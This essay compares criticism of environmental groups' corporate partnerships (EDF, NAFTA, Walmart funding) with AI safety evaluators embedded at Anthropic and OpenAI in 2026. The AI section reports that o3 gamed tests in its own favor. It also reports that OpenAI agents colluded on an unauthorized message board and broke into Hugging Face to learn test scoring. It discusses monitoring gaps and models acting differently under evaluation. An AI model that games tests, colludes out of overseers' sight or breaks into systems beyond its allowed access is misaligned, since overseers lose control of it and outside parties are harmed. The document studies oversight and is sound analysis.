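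## The charge of co-optation and the role of outside pressure

In 2013, 67 groups accused EDF of greenwashing over shale gas. Activists had been making the same charge against the big environmental organizations for more than twenty years, though much of their criticism concerned groups that behaved differently from EDF, including some that took money from oil companies. The critics also tended not to distinguish between four claims: that companies buy a group's cooperation, that a group goes easy on people it needs to keep talking to, that its good name makes bad conduct look respectable, and that it teaches everyone to ask for less.

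### The 1990 letter

In March 1990, the Southwest Organizing Project (1990), a community group in Albuquerque, wrote to the heads of ten national environmental organizations, including Krupp. This was five months before EDF and McDonald's announced their task force. According to High Country News, 100 community, arts and religious leaders signed the letter. One signer, Penny Newman, belonged to the Citizens Clearinghouse for Hazardous Waste, which was then campaigning against McDonald's.

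The signers complained that the national groups protected land without involving the people who lived on it. In a very poor part of northern New Mexico, for example, the Nature Conservancy and the National Audubon Society had opposed sheep grazing by a successful Chicano-run project. The signers also named 11 companies that funded the ten groups, including Exxon, British Petroleum, Dow Chemical, DuPont and General Electric. They wrote that the groups could not represent them "when you are accountable to these interests." They asked the groups to stop working in communities of color within 60 days and not to return until people from those communities made up 35% to 40% of the groups' staff.

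None of the letter's examples involved EDF, and the signers did not specify which company funded which group. Their complaint about who made decisions did fit EDF. That April, the Los Angeles Times' *Race, Poverty Issues Grow Among Environmentalists* described EDF's professional staff as "overwhelmingly well-educated whites." Twenty years later, Krupp told High Country News that the letter had been "galvanizing, important and timely," but he thought the demand to stop operating ignored EDF's good relationships in the regions where it had offices.

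Carl Pope, who ran the Sierra Club for most of the next two decades, credited the letter with starting the club's environmental justice program, which hired its first organizer in 1992. The big groups were less responsive to another open letter in November 1994, from people in 400 grassroots organizations. According to Community Rights US (1994), only the Sierra Club answered, and only briefly.

### The NAFTA endorsement

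In 1993 EDF supported the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). Many environmentalists feared that cheap goods from Mexican factories, where environmental enforcement was weak, would push the United States and Canada to loosen their own rules. In a May letter, seven groups, including EDF, offered to endorse NAFTA if the three governments added enough environmental protection. The governments reached an environmental side agreement in August. On September 15 five of the seven groups and Conservation International appeared with Vice President Al Gore to endorse NAFTA. Mary Kelly, an analyst at a Texas policy center that opposed NAFTA, noted that these groups relied partly on verbal promises from the administration. *Animal and habitat protection groups split on North American Free Trade Agreement* (Animal People, 1993) reported that Defenders of Wildlife, which had signed the May letter,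 found the side agreement too weak and opposed NAFTA.

The side agreement let anyone complain to a new commission that a country was failing to enforce its environmental laws, but only another government could start a dispute that might end in fines or trade sanctions. Krupp told the Senate Finance Committee that September that the talks "did not achieve as much as I would have hoped." He said he could not tell whether Mexico and Canada were bluffing when they claimed to have gone as far as they could, but he feared that a better deal would take years. Pete Emerson, of EDF's Texas office, made a similar argument in the Los Angeles Times' *Environmentalists Split on Trade Pact Pollution Impact* (1993). He said the border's filthy air and water would get worse with or without NAFTA, and that rejecting it would leave environmentalists with no tools to address the problem.

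The Los Angeles Times counted 7.5 million members in the six groups that supported NAFTA, compared with 2.3 million in the Sierra Club and Greenpeace, which opposed it. The Clinton White House's *NAFTA Notes* (1993) used the same 7.5 million figure to promote the agreement. In November the House approved it by 234 to 200.

People still disagree about what NAFTA did to the environment. The Sierra Club's *New Report Reveals Environmental Costs of North American Free Trade Agreement* (2014) called the damage the inevitable result of putting corporate profits first. *Trade liberalization and the environment* (Cherniwchan, 2017) attributed to NAFTA nearly two thirds of the drop in sulfur dioxide and particle pollution from American factories between 1994 and 1998. That finding counts against the fear that free trade would make American industry dirtier, but it doesn't cover Mexico. It is also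 weak support for EDF's bargain, because Cherniwchan credits the trade agreement itself, not the enforcement commission the groups had negotiated for.

### From *Losing Ground* to Naomi Klein

The investigative journalist Mark Dowie turned these complaints into a book, *Losing Ground*, in 1995. He thought the national groups were "courting irrelevance" because they had grown too close to the companies and legislators they were supposed to influence. *Backsliding*, Daly's (1995) review of the book, quotes him as calling market incentives a label for "every possible concession to free enterprise." Dowie put his hopes in a "fourth wave" of local activists like Lois Gibbs.

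One of Dowie's stories was about Jay Hair, the president of the National Wildlife Federation. Hair attended a breakfast at which the head of Waste Management, who sat on the Federation's board, asked William Reilly of EPA for help with two regulatory problems. Reilly agreed to change the agency's policy. Hair opposed the change, but after a congressional inquiry he admitted that his involvement in the meeting had been "injudicious." Daly mostly admired the book but thought Dowie blamed the national groups for failures that were also the fault of Congress and the foundations.

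Christine MacDonald, who had worked in Conservation International's media office, accused the big conservation groups in her book *Green, Inc.* (2008) of taking polluters' money and praising them in return. She told the journalist Johann Hari about a 2006 meeting where the staff discussed a new project with BP. The day before, she had read that the EPA had condemned BP for running the country's most polluting plant, but nobody at the meeting would talk about it.

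"The Wrong Kind of Green," Hari's March 2010 article in *The Nation*, drew on her book and argued that companies bought "reputation insurance" by donating to groups that then gave them environmental awards. Hari also described a Bolivian forest that the Nature Conservancy, BP and two utilities had set aside. They said this would keep 55 million tons of carbon dioxide out of the air, which would justify emitting the same amount elsewhere. Greenpeace found that some of the loggers had simply moved to the next forest, and the project later cut its estimate to 5.8 million tons or less.

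The Nation published the replies of Dorsey, Koenig and colleagues in *Conservation Groups & Corporate Cash*. The National Wildlife Federation said that corporate partnerships supplied less than 0.5% of its funding. Hair's widow wrote that he had sued Exxon after the Exxon Valdez oil spill, which a company buying reputation insurance would not expect. William Ruckelshaus, who had banned DDT as head of EPA, called it "utter nonsense" to say that people who look for common ground with companies are selling out. The Nature Conservancy called the article inaccurate and referred readers to its website, and Hari pointed out that it had named no errors. EDF was not among the groups that replied.

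Naomi Klein, the Canadian writer, went further and said the big green groups had done more harm than good. In *This Changes Everything* (2014), she reported that the Nature Conservancy had earned money from a gas well on a Texas preserve meant to protect one of the world's rarest birds. Genevieve LeBaron defended Klein in *Green NGOs cannot take big business cash and save planet*, published in The Conversation. She argued that partnerships improve individual products while total consumption keeps rising, and so help legitimize business as usual. Tom Murray, who ran EDF's corporate partnerships, replied that he fully agreed with LeBaron's headline about money, but that her real objection was to working with companies at all.

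### Money

Hoffman (2009), in *Shades of Green*, used the websites of 69 of the largest American environmental groups to map their corporate ties. He found 44 with ties to companies and 25 without. The groups with ties had an average budget of $24.3 million, compared with $7.6 million for the rest. MacDonald considers such sums too strong a temptation, but the figures do not show that corporate money made those groups big. Companies may prefer partners that are already large and well known.

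EDF has stricter rules on corporate donations than most. Under its *Cause marketing and fundraising requests*, EDF turns down donations from any company that it is working with or suing, or that might benefit from a policy it promotes. It also refuses money from whole industries, including oil and gas, chemicals and electric utilities. Its *Corporate giving policy* is looser abroad, where EDF may accept corporate gifts after a review, partly because companies are a main source of charity in some countries.

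But the rule does not cover a company's owners. Sam Walton's heirs own more than half of Walmart. The Institute for Local Self-Reliance, which campaigns against big chains, reported that their family foundation had given EDF $66 million since 2005. Over the two most recent years, the foundation's grants came to about an eighth of EDF's budget. EDF's staff had been telling reporters and readers that EDF took no money from Walmart, without mentioning the family. The New York Times repeated the claim and then had to publish a correction.

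Murray, in *Why EDF celebrates Walmart's environmental gains*, replied that the grants were public and paid for habitat and conservation work, not for the Walmart partnership. Sam Rawlings Walton, a grandson of the founder, sat on EDF's board, but Murray said trustees had to stay out of decisions about businesses they had ties to. EDF now depends less on the family. Tax filings collected in Grantable's *Environmental Defense Fund Incorporated* show $9.7 million from the Walton foundation in 2024 and 2025, about 5.5% of the $176.6 million in grants recorded for those years.

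The Walton money probably explains little about how EDF treats Walmart. EDF treated McDonald's just as generously, though McDonald's gave it no money, and was still repeating the company's waste figures twenty years later. It made some of its biggest concessions in the climate coalition, to companies whose donations it would have refused. Its methane research hurt the gas producers that had helped pay for it. Still, an eighth of the budget is a lot to risk by criticizing Walmart, and readers of EDF's praise for the company deserved to know about the donations.

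The gas industry's donations to the Sierra Club are a better example of how funding can matter. In his reply to Hari, Pope boasted that the club's members had blocked 119 coal plants. He did not mention that the club had taken millions of dollars from the gas industry, most of it from Chesapeake Energy, which gained whenever a coal plant was canceled. The club already opposed coal, so Chesapeake could serve its own interests just by funding the part of the club's work that it liked.

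### Dependence on access

Hari himself noticed that money could not explain everything. The Center for Biological Diversity had petitioned the EPA to limit carbon dioxide in the atmosphere to 350 parts per million, which was below the existing level. The Sierra Club opposed the petition, although as far as Hari knew it took no money from the worst polluters. He concluded that its leaders had come to judge every proposal by whether the Senate would pass it. Kierán Suckling, the Center's director, told him that the big groups praised each climate bill however weak it was. Suckling said that once politicians know they have a group's support, "they don't need to give you anything."

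The climate bill fits his description. EDF praised a House compromise that gave up most of what it had originally wanted, and senators then asked for more concessions. But it is not clear that holding out would have worked better. Suckling admired the way the Chamber of Commerce takes an extreme position and makes others move toward it, but the Chamber, unlike the environmental groups, was content with no bill at all. Suckling's own petition failed too, since EPA never set the limit.

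EDF was tougher in its earlier negotiations. It refused to back the acid rain bill without a cap, and it threatened to disown McDonald's recycling plan. Both relationships were new, and EDF could have ended either one without losing much. By 2009 it had put years of work into the climate coalition, and Krupp had staked his reputation on it. Dependence on access is therefore more dangerous late in a partnership than at the start, and early toughness is poor evidence of how a group will behave later.

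Giving up the right to object is not always a sign of dependence. According to Global Energy Monitor, whose page on EDF is highly critical, EDF and NRDC promised not to campaign against TXU's three remaining coal plants after the company agreed to drop the other eight. The groups got a large and specific concession in return. By contrast, EDF endorsed NAFTA even though Krupp admitted that he did not know whether he could have got more.

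### Lending a good name

NAFTA is also the clearest case of a politician using the groups' reputations. The White House cited their total membership of 7.5 million as if it showed support for the trade agreement, although members had not endorsed it by paying dues to protect wildlife. Nobody knows whether this changed any votes in the House.

The Sierra Club sold its endorsement more directly. In 2008 it let Clorox put the club's logo on a line of "green" cleaning products in exchange for 5% of the revenue, according to Thomas Lyon's article for Resources for the Future. The co-chair of the club's own toxics committee said, "We never approved the product line." Pope replied that the club had spent four months checking the products against EPA's strictest standard, and that nobody had since shown them to be worse than advertised. Lyon also worries that an endorsement can increase sales so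 much that total pollution rises, even if each bottle is cleaner.

A company that improves deserves some credit, but the praise should match its conduct. EDF's endorsement of McDonald's mostly met that standard, while its claims for later partnerships were weaker. In his reply about Walmart, Murray listed numbers that he said "speak for themselves." The largest, 20 million metric tons of greenhouse gases, was a cut Walmart had promised, not one it had made. He also cited the FedEx hybrid as a success that had spread to hundreds of fleets, though FedEx itself had bought very few.

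### Asking for less

Michael Fischer, a former director of the Sierra Club, told Dowie that its leaders knew they could not "just walk into Congress and say no more clearcutting." Daly notes that a small coalition of local groups was doing just that. He thought its bill to ban clearcutting in the national forests had perhaps more support than any other forestry bill in that Congress. He argues that when the big groups settle for less, legislators can dismiss stronger proposals as unrealistic. MacDonald (2010), not the MacDonald who wrote *Green, Inc.*, describes a slower version of this process, in which large conservation organizations adopted ideas about development that posed little threat of regulation to business.

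This is the hardest claim to test, because a demand that nobody makes leaves no record. EDF's history shows traces of it. The McDonald's task force did not question disposable packaging, and Krupp dismissed a simpler climate bill. Suckling gives a more concrete example. The big groups promoted the climate bill as a better alternative to regulation under the Clean Air Act, which made it easier for senators to offer to trade away EPA's existing powers for votes. When the bill failed, those powers were the government's main remaining tool.

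EDF has also sometimes made a demand seem more reasonable. Most environmentalists saw a permanent national cap on sulfur dioxide as a distant hope until EDF insisted on one. A weak climate law is usually better than none, because most kinds of damage get worse with each fraction of a degree, even if some may be irreversible past a certain point. Hari therefore goes too far when he says that any climate law the Senate could pass would be useless, since one "can't jump halfway across a chasm." The danger is that a weak law takes the place of a stronger one that was within reach.

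### What research finds about radical flanks

EDF's defenders answer that a movement needs both confrontational and moderate groups, and many of its critics partly agree. Protesters frighten a company, and a moderate group then offers it a way out. Sociologists call the influence of confrontational groups on moderate ones the radical flank effect. It can also hurt the moderate groups, if the protesters make the whole movement look bad.

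The best-known historical evidence comes from the sociologist Herbert Haines's *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights* (1984), which traced the outside income of seven major civil rights organizations from 1957 to 1970. As parts of the movement grew more militant, moderate groups such as the National Urban League received much more money, while the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee lost many of its white donors. Corporations, foundations and the federal government became more important sources. Haines concluded that militancy had helped the moderates, but he had no comparison movement, and donors may also have been responding to the moderates' own victories. He thought some corporate donors wanted to calm Black protest in the cities by meeting its more manageable demands, which a critic like Dowie could call co-optation.

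Experiments can isolate the effect better. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) showed 2,772 people descriptions of animal rights and climate groups. People supported a moderate group more when its movement also included a group that used radical tactics, such as destroying property. The moderates looked more reasonable by contrast, although their description had not changed. A group with radical aims but ordinary tactics did not have this effect.

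Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) found something similar outside the laboratory. They surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil, a group opposed to new oil and gas projects, disrupted the M25 motorway around London in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. It rose most among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. But the change was small, and the study had no control group, so other news could have contributed.

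Disruptive protests usually reduce support for the protesters' own movement. In six experiments, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff (2020) found that blocking highways or vandalizing property made people less supportive of the movement that did it. In a 2022 survey by the University of Pennsylvania, 46% of Americans said disruptive climate protests reduced their support for efforts to deal with climate change, and 13% said the protests increased it. The experiments are better evidence than the survey, because people are not very good at judging what changes their minds. Violence seems to be worse. Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock (2015) compared 106 mass nonviolent campaigns and found that having an armed group on the same side did not help on average and tended to reduce participation.

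These results are compatible, since a protest can make its organizers unpopular and a moderate group more popular at the same time. But most of the studies measure opinions or donations, and none measures whether the moderates then negotiate a better deal. They also cover only how radicals affect moderates. Daly complained of the reverse, that moderates make radicals look extreme, which has been studied much less.

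A study by Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman, who had also mapped corporate ties, suggests that outsiders can widen a debate. They analyzed about 42,000 news articles on climate change from 2011 to 2015, when the group 350.org was urging universities to sell their shares in fossil fuel companies. Few universities did, but once the campaign was in the news, less radical ideas such as a carbon tax got more attention. Something else may have caused the increase, but if the campaign did, protest can partly undo the narrowing that Dowie described.

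### Good cops and bad cops

Lyon calls groups that threaten companies "bad cops" and groups that offer them help and endorsements "good cops." A bad cop can win alone, as the Rainforest Action Network did in 1999 when Home Depot, after a two-year campaign, promised to stop selling wood from endangered forests. One group can also play both parts. Greenpeace got Nike and Timberland to cancel contracts with a leather company linked to deforestation in the Amazon, then agreed on a moratorium with the big ranching companies. Greenpeace takes no corporate money, and its director, Phil Radford, wrote in reply to Hari that working with companies is fine "as long as you are independent."

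Pressure can also backfire. Lyon observes that activists prefer to target companies that seem willing to change, so a company that gives in may face further demands, which gives companies a reason to build a reputation for stubbornness. *Reaction Paper for Emily* (Greenspan, 2005), a student's notes for an MIT course, reports a finding by Erika Sasser and colleagues that campaigns against forestry companies unintentionally united many of them behind a certification program run by their own industry, because they deeply distrusted the environmentalists' program.

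An example with invented numbers shows why a company under pressure may still choose a weak agreement. Suppose a campaign creates a 20% chance that the company will lose $30 million in sales, an expected loss of $6 million. The company can sign a strong agreement that costs $2 million or a weak one that costs $0.5 million. A respected environmental group would endorse either.

| | No deal | Strong deal | Weak deal |
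|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the deal | $0 | $2 million | $0.5 million |
| Chance of losing $30 million | 20% | 5% | 8% |
| Expected loss | $6 million | $1.5 million | $2.4 million |
| Total expected cost | $6 million | $3.5 million | $2.9 million |
| Gain from signing | | $2.5 million | $3.1 million |

The company would have no reason to sign either deal without the campaign. The campaign makes both worth signing, but the weak one is worth $0.6 million more to the company because the endorsement, which comes with either deal, is most of what calms customers.

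Enough pressure would make the strong deal the better choice for the company. If the percentages stayed the same, this would happen once the possible loss exceeded $50 million, because the strong deal's extra protection would then be worth more than its extra cost. But the endorsing group can get the same result without more protests by refusing to endorse the weak deal. If the company then had a 15% chance of the loss under the weak deal instead of 8%, that deal would gain it only $1 million, and it would choose the strong one. Any chance above 10% would be enough.

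Krupp did roughly this in October 1990, when he rejected the weak deal by refusing to endorse McDonald's recycling plan. At the Center for Sustainable Shale Development, EDF endorsed standards that many other groups considered weak. Those groups kept attacking, so the companies got less protection than they had probably hoped for, which may be one reason so few other companies joined.

Refusing a weak deal works only if the company cannot get an equally respected endorsement elsewhere. If EDF turns the deal down and another well-known group accepts it, EDF loses its access to the company, and the company still gets the protection of an endorsement. The forestry companies went further and set up their own certifier.

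## AI safety organizations inside frontier companies, 2017 to 2026

AI safety organizations try to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including harm their developers never intended. Some campaign against the frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, while others have tried to work with them. In 2017 a grantmaker gave OpenAI money and took a seat on its board. Nonprofit groups later began testing new models before release, and since October 2026 some of these outside evaluators have been moving into the offices of Anthropic and OpenAI. They face the same risks that EDF's critics described. Taking a company's money, needing to stay on good terms with it, lending it their reputation, or getting used to asking for less could weaken them.

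### A seat on OpenAI's board

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, announced in March 2017 that it would give OpenAI $30 million over three years. OpenAI was then a nonprofit little more than a year old. As part of the arrangement, Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director would oversee its work on safety and governance.

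Open Philanthropy said in its announcement that it expected the partnership to do more good than the money, which added only 3% to the $1 billion OpenAI's backers had already pledged. Open Philanthropy thought advanced AI could be very dangerous and wanted some influence over a likely leader in the field. The announcement also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei, whose brother Dario worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy.

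The influence did not last. OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019 and took a large investment from Microsoft. The Amodeis and several colleagues left and founded a competitor, Anthropic, in 2021, and Karnofsky gave up his board seat the same year. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, then joined the board. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned within five days, and Toner left the board.

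Formally, a board seat is stronger access than anything EDF negotiated with a company, because directors can fire the chief executive. But OpenAI's directors could not keep Altman out once the staff and the main investor sided with him. Toner did not represent Open Philanthropy, so her defeat is only indirect evidence about the grant. Karnofsky may have improved OpenAI's early safety work in ways outsiders never saw. Still, by the end of 2023 the grant had given Open Philanthropy no lasting control, and OpenAI would almost certainly have grown without the money.

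### Testing models before release

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it let a small team at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, test the model. The team checked whether GPT-4 could acquire money, copy itself to other computers and avoid shutdown. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was ineffective at these tasks, but that the team had not tested the final version. The team became an independent nonprofit later that year and now calls itself METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research.

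OpenAI has since given other outside groups early versions of its models. Before it released GPT-5, for example, outsiders tested whether the model would deceive people, evade oversight or help with hacking. But the company decided how long the testers had and what they could use. METR has said that nondisclosure agreements covered some of its early work and that it lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation.

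TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported METR's complaint that it had less time to test OpenAI's o3 model than it had for an earlier one, o1. METR still noticed that o3 tended to manipulate tests in its own favor. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety. METR considered testing a model's abilities before release "not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself."

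In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, another evaluator, argued that external testers need to work inside AI companies. Developers use new models internally, often long before release, and a model could do serious damage during that time. The danger also depends on the company's practices, such as whether it monitors every use of a model and what it does when something looks wrong. A model may also realize it is being tested and behave better than usual.

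The best example came during a cybersecurity test in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo argues that testing a finished model could not have caught this because the problem arose much earlier in development.

By then METR was already looking further inside the companies. It started reviewing Anthropic's internal risk assessments in 2025. In February and March 2026 it ran a trial with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company let METR use its most capable internal model and read the model's raw chain of thought, the text it produces while working through a problem. The participation of four competitors suggests that they already valued METR's reputation.

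### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give outside evaluators lasting access much like an employee's, and Altman promised the same. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published by Anthropic on October 15, announced that a team from METR had begun work on these terms. Anthropic argued that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help criminals or competitors, but that evaluators could see the secret material and tell the public what they concluded.

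The Japanese news editor 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that six METR employees have company computers, a place to work and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. They cannot see customer data, material covered by attorney-client privilege or, normally, the internal design of the models. Anthropic says it withholds the design because METR also works with its competitors, a leak would be damaging, and the information seldom matters for judging risk. It has encouraged its employees to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues working on the same problems.

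Anthropic cannot stop METR from publishing, but it can require METR to remove certain categories of information. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic decides what falls into those categories. METR may say publicly how much access it had. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access. For a narrow study, the company chooses what they see, and they need its approval to publish.

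Anthropic also set a standard that independent evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it for money. Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic hired as an evaluator in September, does not meet that standard. Accenture's business includes helping companies adopt AI, and it and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic is paying the firm while saying that pooled or government money would be better. Anthropic admits in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there is no settled way to fund this work.

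METR accepts free use of AI companies' models but not cash. Anthropic is discussing an arrangement in which METR and other nonprofits would pay for part of the work done inside the company.

### Four evaluators at OpenAI

On November 16 OpenAI announced its own program in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It had signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each for a different job. Apollo and Transluce have published accounts of their terms, which are narrower than METR's at Anthropic.

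| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Meant to be ongoing | Four months | Six weeks, from early December |
| What evaluators can see | About as much as Anthropic's own risk team, with a few exclusions | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and transcripts of earlier runs |
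| What the company can remove from reports | Information in set categories, as Anthropic interprets them | Confidential information, but not findings just because they are unfavorable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What evaluators can say about limits | How much access they really had | How removals affected their conclusions | Which requests OpenAI refused and whether its restrictions affected the conclusions |

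Apollo Research will look for signs that models try to undermine their developer's control, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviors like deception. Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. METR will search for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful results. METR sets its own priorities within that run.

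Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* discloses the terms of the six-week pilot. Transluce and its staff take no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and desks. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will use at least one unreleased OpenAI model, but may publish results only about released ones. The complete report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes.

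That last restriction is serious. Apollo's main argument for working inside companies is that models can be dangerous before release. If Transluce finds a problem in an unreleased model, the committee will learn about it but the public will not.

Apollo faces a different restriction on publishing what employees tell it. Under the rule quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can publish such information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that the company had skipped a safety test to meet a deadline, Apollo could look for proof in the documents it is allowed to see. If it found none, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could say that OpenAI had refused and that this limited Apollo's conclusions, but it could not report what the engineer had said.

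This rule is defensible because an employee can be mistaken and a company should get a chance to correct errors. But it also lets OpenAI keep embarrassing facts out of a report without denying them.

OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the company's principles for evaluators include time to fix problems before findings are published. Security researchers commonly give companies this time because a report on an unrepaired flaw could help an attacker. The delay is harder to justify when the finding is about a company's judgment and reveals no flaw an attacker could use.

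Many researchers thought the program fell well short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an OpenAI employee whom the company has not approved in advance approaches an Apollo evaluator, the evaluator must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

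OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to talk to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, was glad that OpenAI had admitted credible groups at all, since nobody had forced it to. But he noticed that OpenAI's announcement did not mention Altman's promise. The announcement presented the program as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies had pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

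Both companies admit evaluators voluntarily. OpenAI's two pilots end within months, so it can end access by not renewing them. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. Anthropic has made a longer commitment, and ending it early would be embarrassing after the publicity it has received. EDF likewise had little more than embarrassment to threaten McDonald's with in 1990.

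### What the evaluators found

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in is the best example of what an outside group can add after an incident. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August 2026, METR found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI thought were isolated from each other had communicated on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning how the test was scored rather than stealing the answers. The public would have known about the break-in without METR, because Hugging Face was the victim, but it would have known much less about the agents' reasoning, which METR needed OpenAI's cooperation to study.

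METR's reviews of Anthropic have been fairly critical. On October 20 it published one on the risk that Anthropic's models would act against the company's intentions. METR wrote it under older terms that let Anthropic block the review or delete any part of it, but 春夏冬 reports that Anthropic did neither. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe was low as of July 15, but said this was mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and it doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably detect a high risk.

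The reason the risk is low matters more than the agreement that it is low. Good safeguards may keep the risk low as models improve, but if it is low only because the models are limited, it will grow with each new model unless the safeguards improve too. A reader who had only Anthropic's conclusion could easily have missed this distinction. METR also urged Anthropic to release four pieces of information that it had cut from the public version of its report. Some of the withheld material had convinced METR that monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume.

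METR issued two more reports on November 5, about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had said publicly in August that AI made this research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." A factor of 2 would mean doing a year's research in six months. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it put the most likely figure just below 2 but said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two."

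Anthropic's wording was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but a reader could just as well have taken it to mean 1.3. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. NPR linked METR's findings to new calls for laws against letting AI build more powerful AI without human involvement.

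The public still has to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers go faster. A safety group should share that concern, since faster competitors would make the problem worse, but a company that only wanted to protect its lead would give the same reason. For this assessment, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, a broader right than the one it had described in October. METR was able to publish its main conclusions about risk and a list of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

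It is harder to show that the evaluators have changed what companies do, but there are some examples. After an earlier review, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version of its February risk report along lines the two had discussed. A METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses, which the company could then fix. After METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents in October, OpenAI said it now monitored all reinforcement learning and all testing of its most capable models.

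The change at OpenAI is the clearest result so far, because it affects how the company runs its models every day. OpenAI had other reasons to act, since its agents had broken into another company three months earlier. It would probably have added some monitoring anyway, but METR could tell it where to look.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics and biological attacks, did a similar review of the biological risks of Anthropic's models. It received an unedited risk report and 110 pages of other material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 of its questions over two months. SecureBio agreed with Anthropic that the chance of Claude Opus 4.6 enabling a catastrophe with a known chemical or biological weapon was very small but not negligible. Anthropic had the right to veto or edit the review. This makes a favorable result weaker evidence than a critical one, since readers cannot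 tell whether Anthropic would have let an unfavorable review be published unchanged.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust." The Associated Press gave both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

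The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he had been told the problem was how he communicated with it. The three wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged other employees from disagreeing openly about safety.

Outsiders cannot settle who is right without seeing what the researchers sent and which rules applied. A company can have a proper rule about confidential information and still enforce it selectively. The two accounts are also partly compatible, since Korbak could have shared something with METR in a way that broke the rules while believing that his job required him to share it.

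Whatever the truth about the firings, they are bad for outside evaluation. Von Arx told NPR that employees help evaluators see what they are missing. An employee who has just seen three colleagues lose their jobs, one of them apparently over contact with an evaluator, has good reason to say less. The rules OpenAI announced five weeks later may help a little by clarifying which conversations the company permits, but they also give it more control over who talks. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

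### The charge of safetywashing

PauseAI, a protest movement that wants governments to halt the development of more powerful AI, considers this kind of access safetywashing, meaning that it makes a company look safer than its conduct warrants. On this view, evaluators reassure politicians and the public while the company keeps building the systems that worried the evaluators. Better monitoring would do little to satisfy PauseAI, because it wants the company to stop building them.

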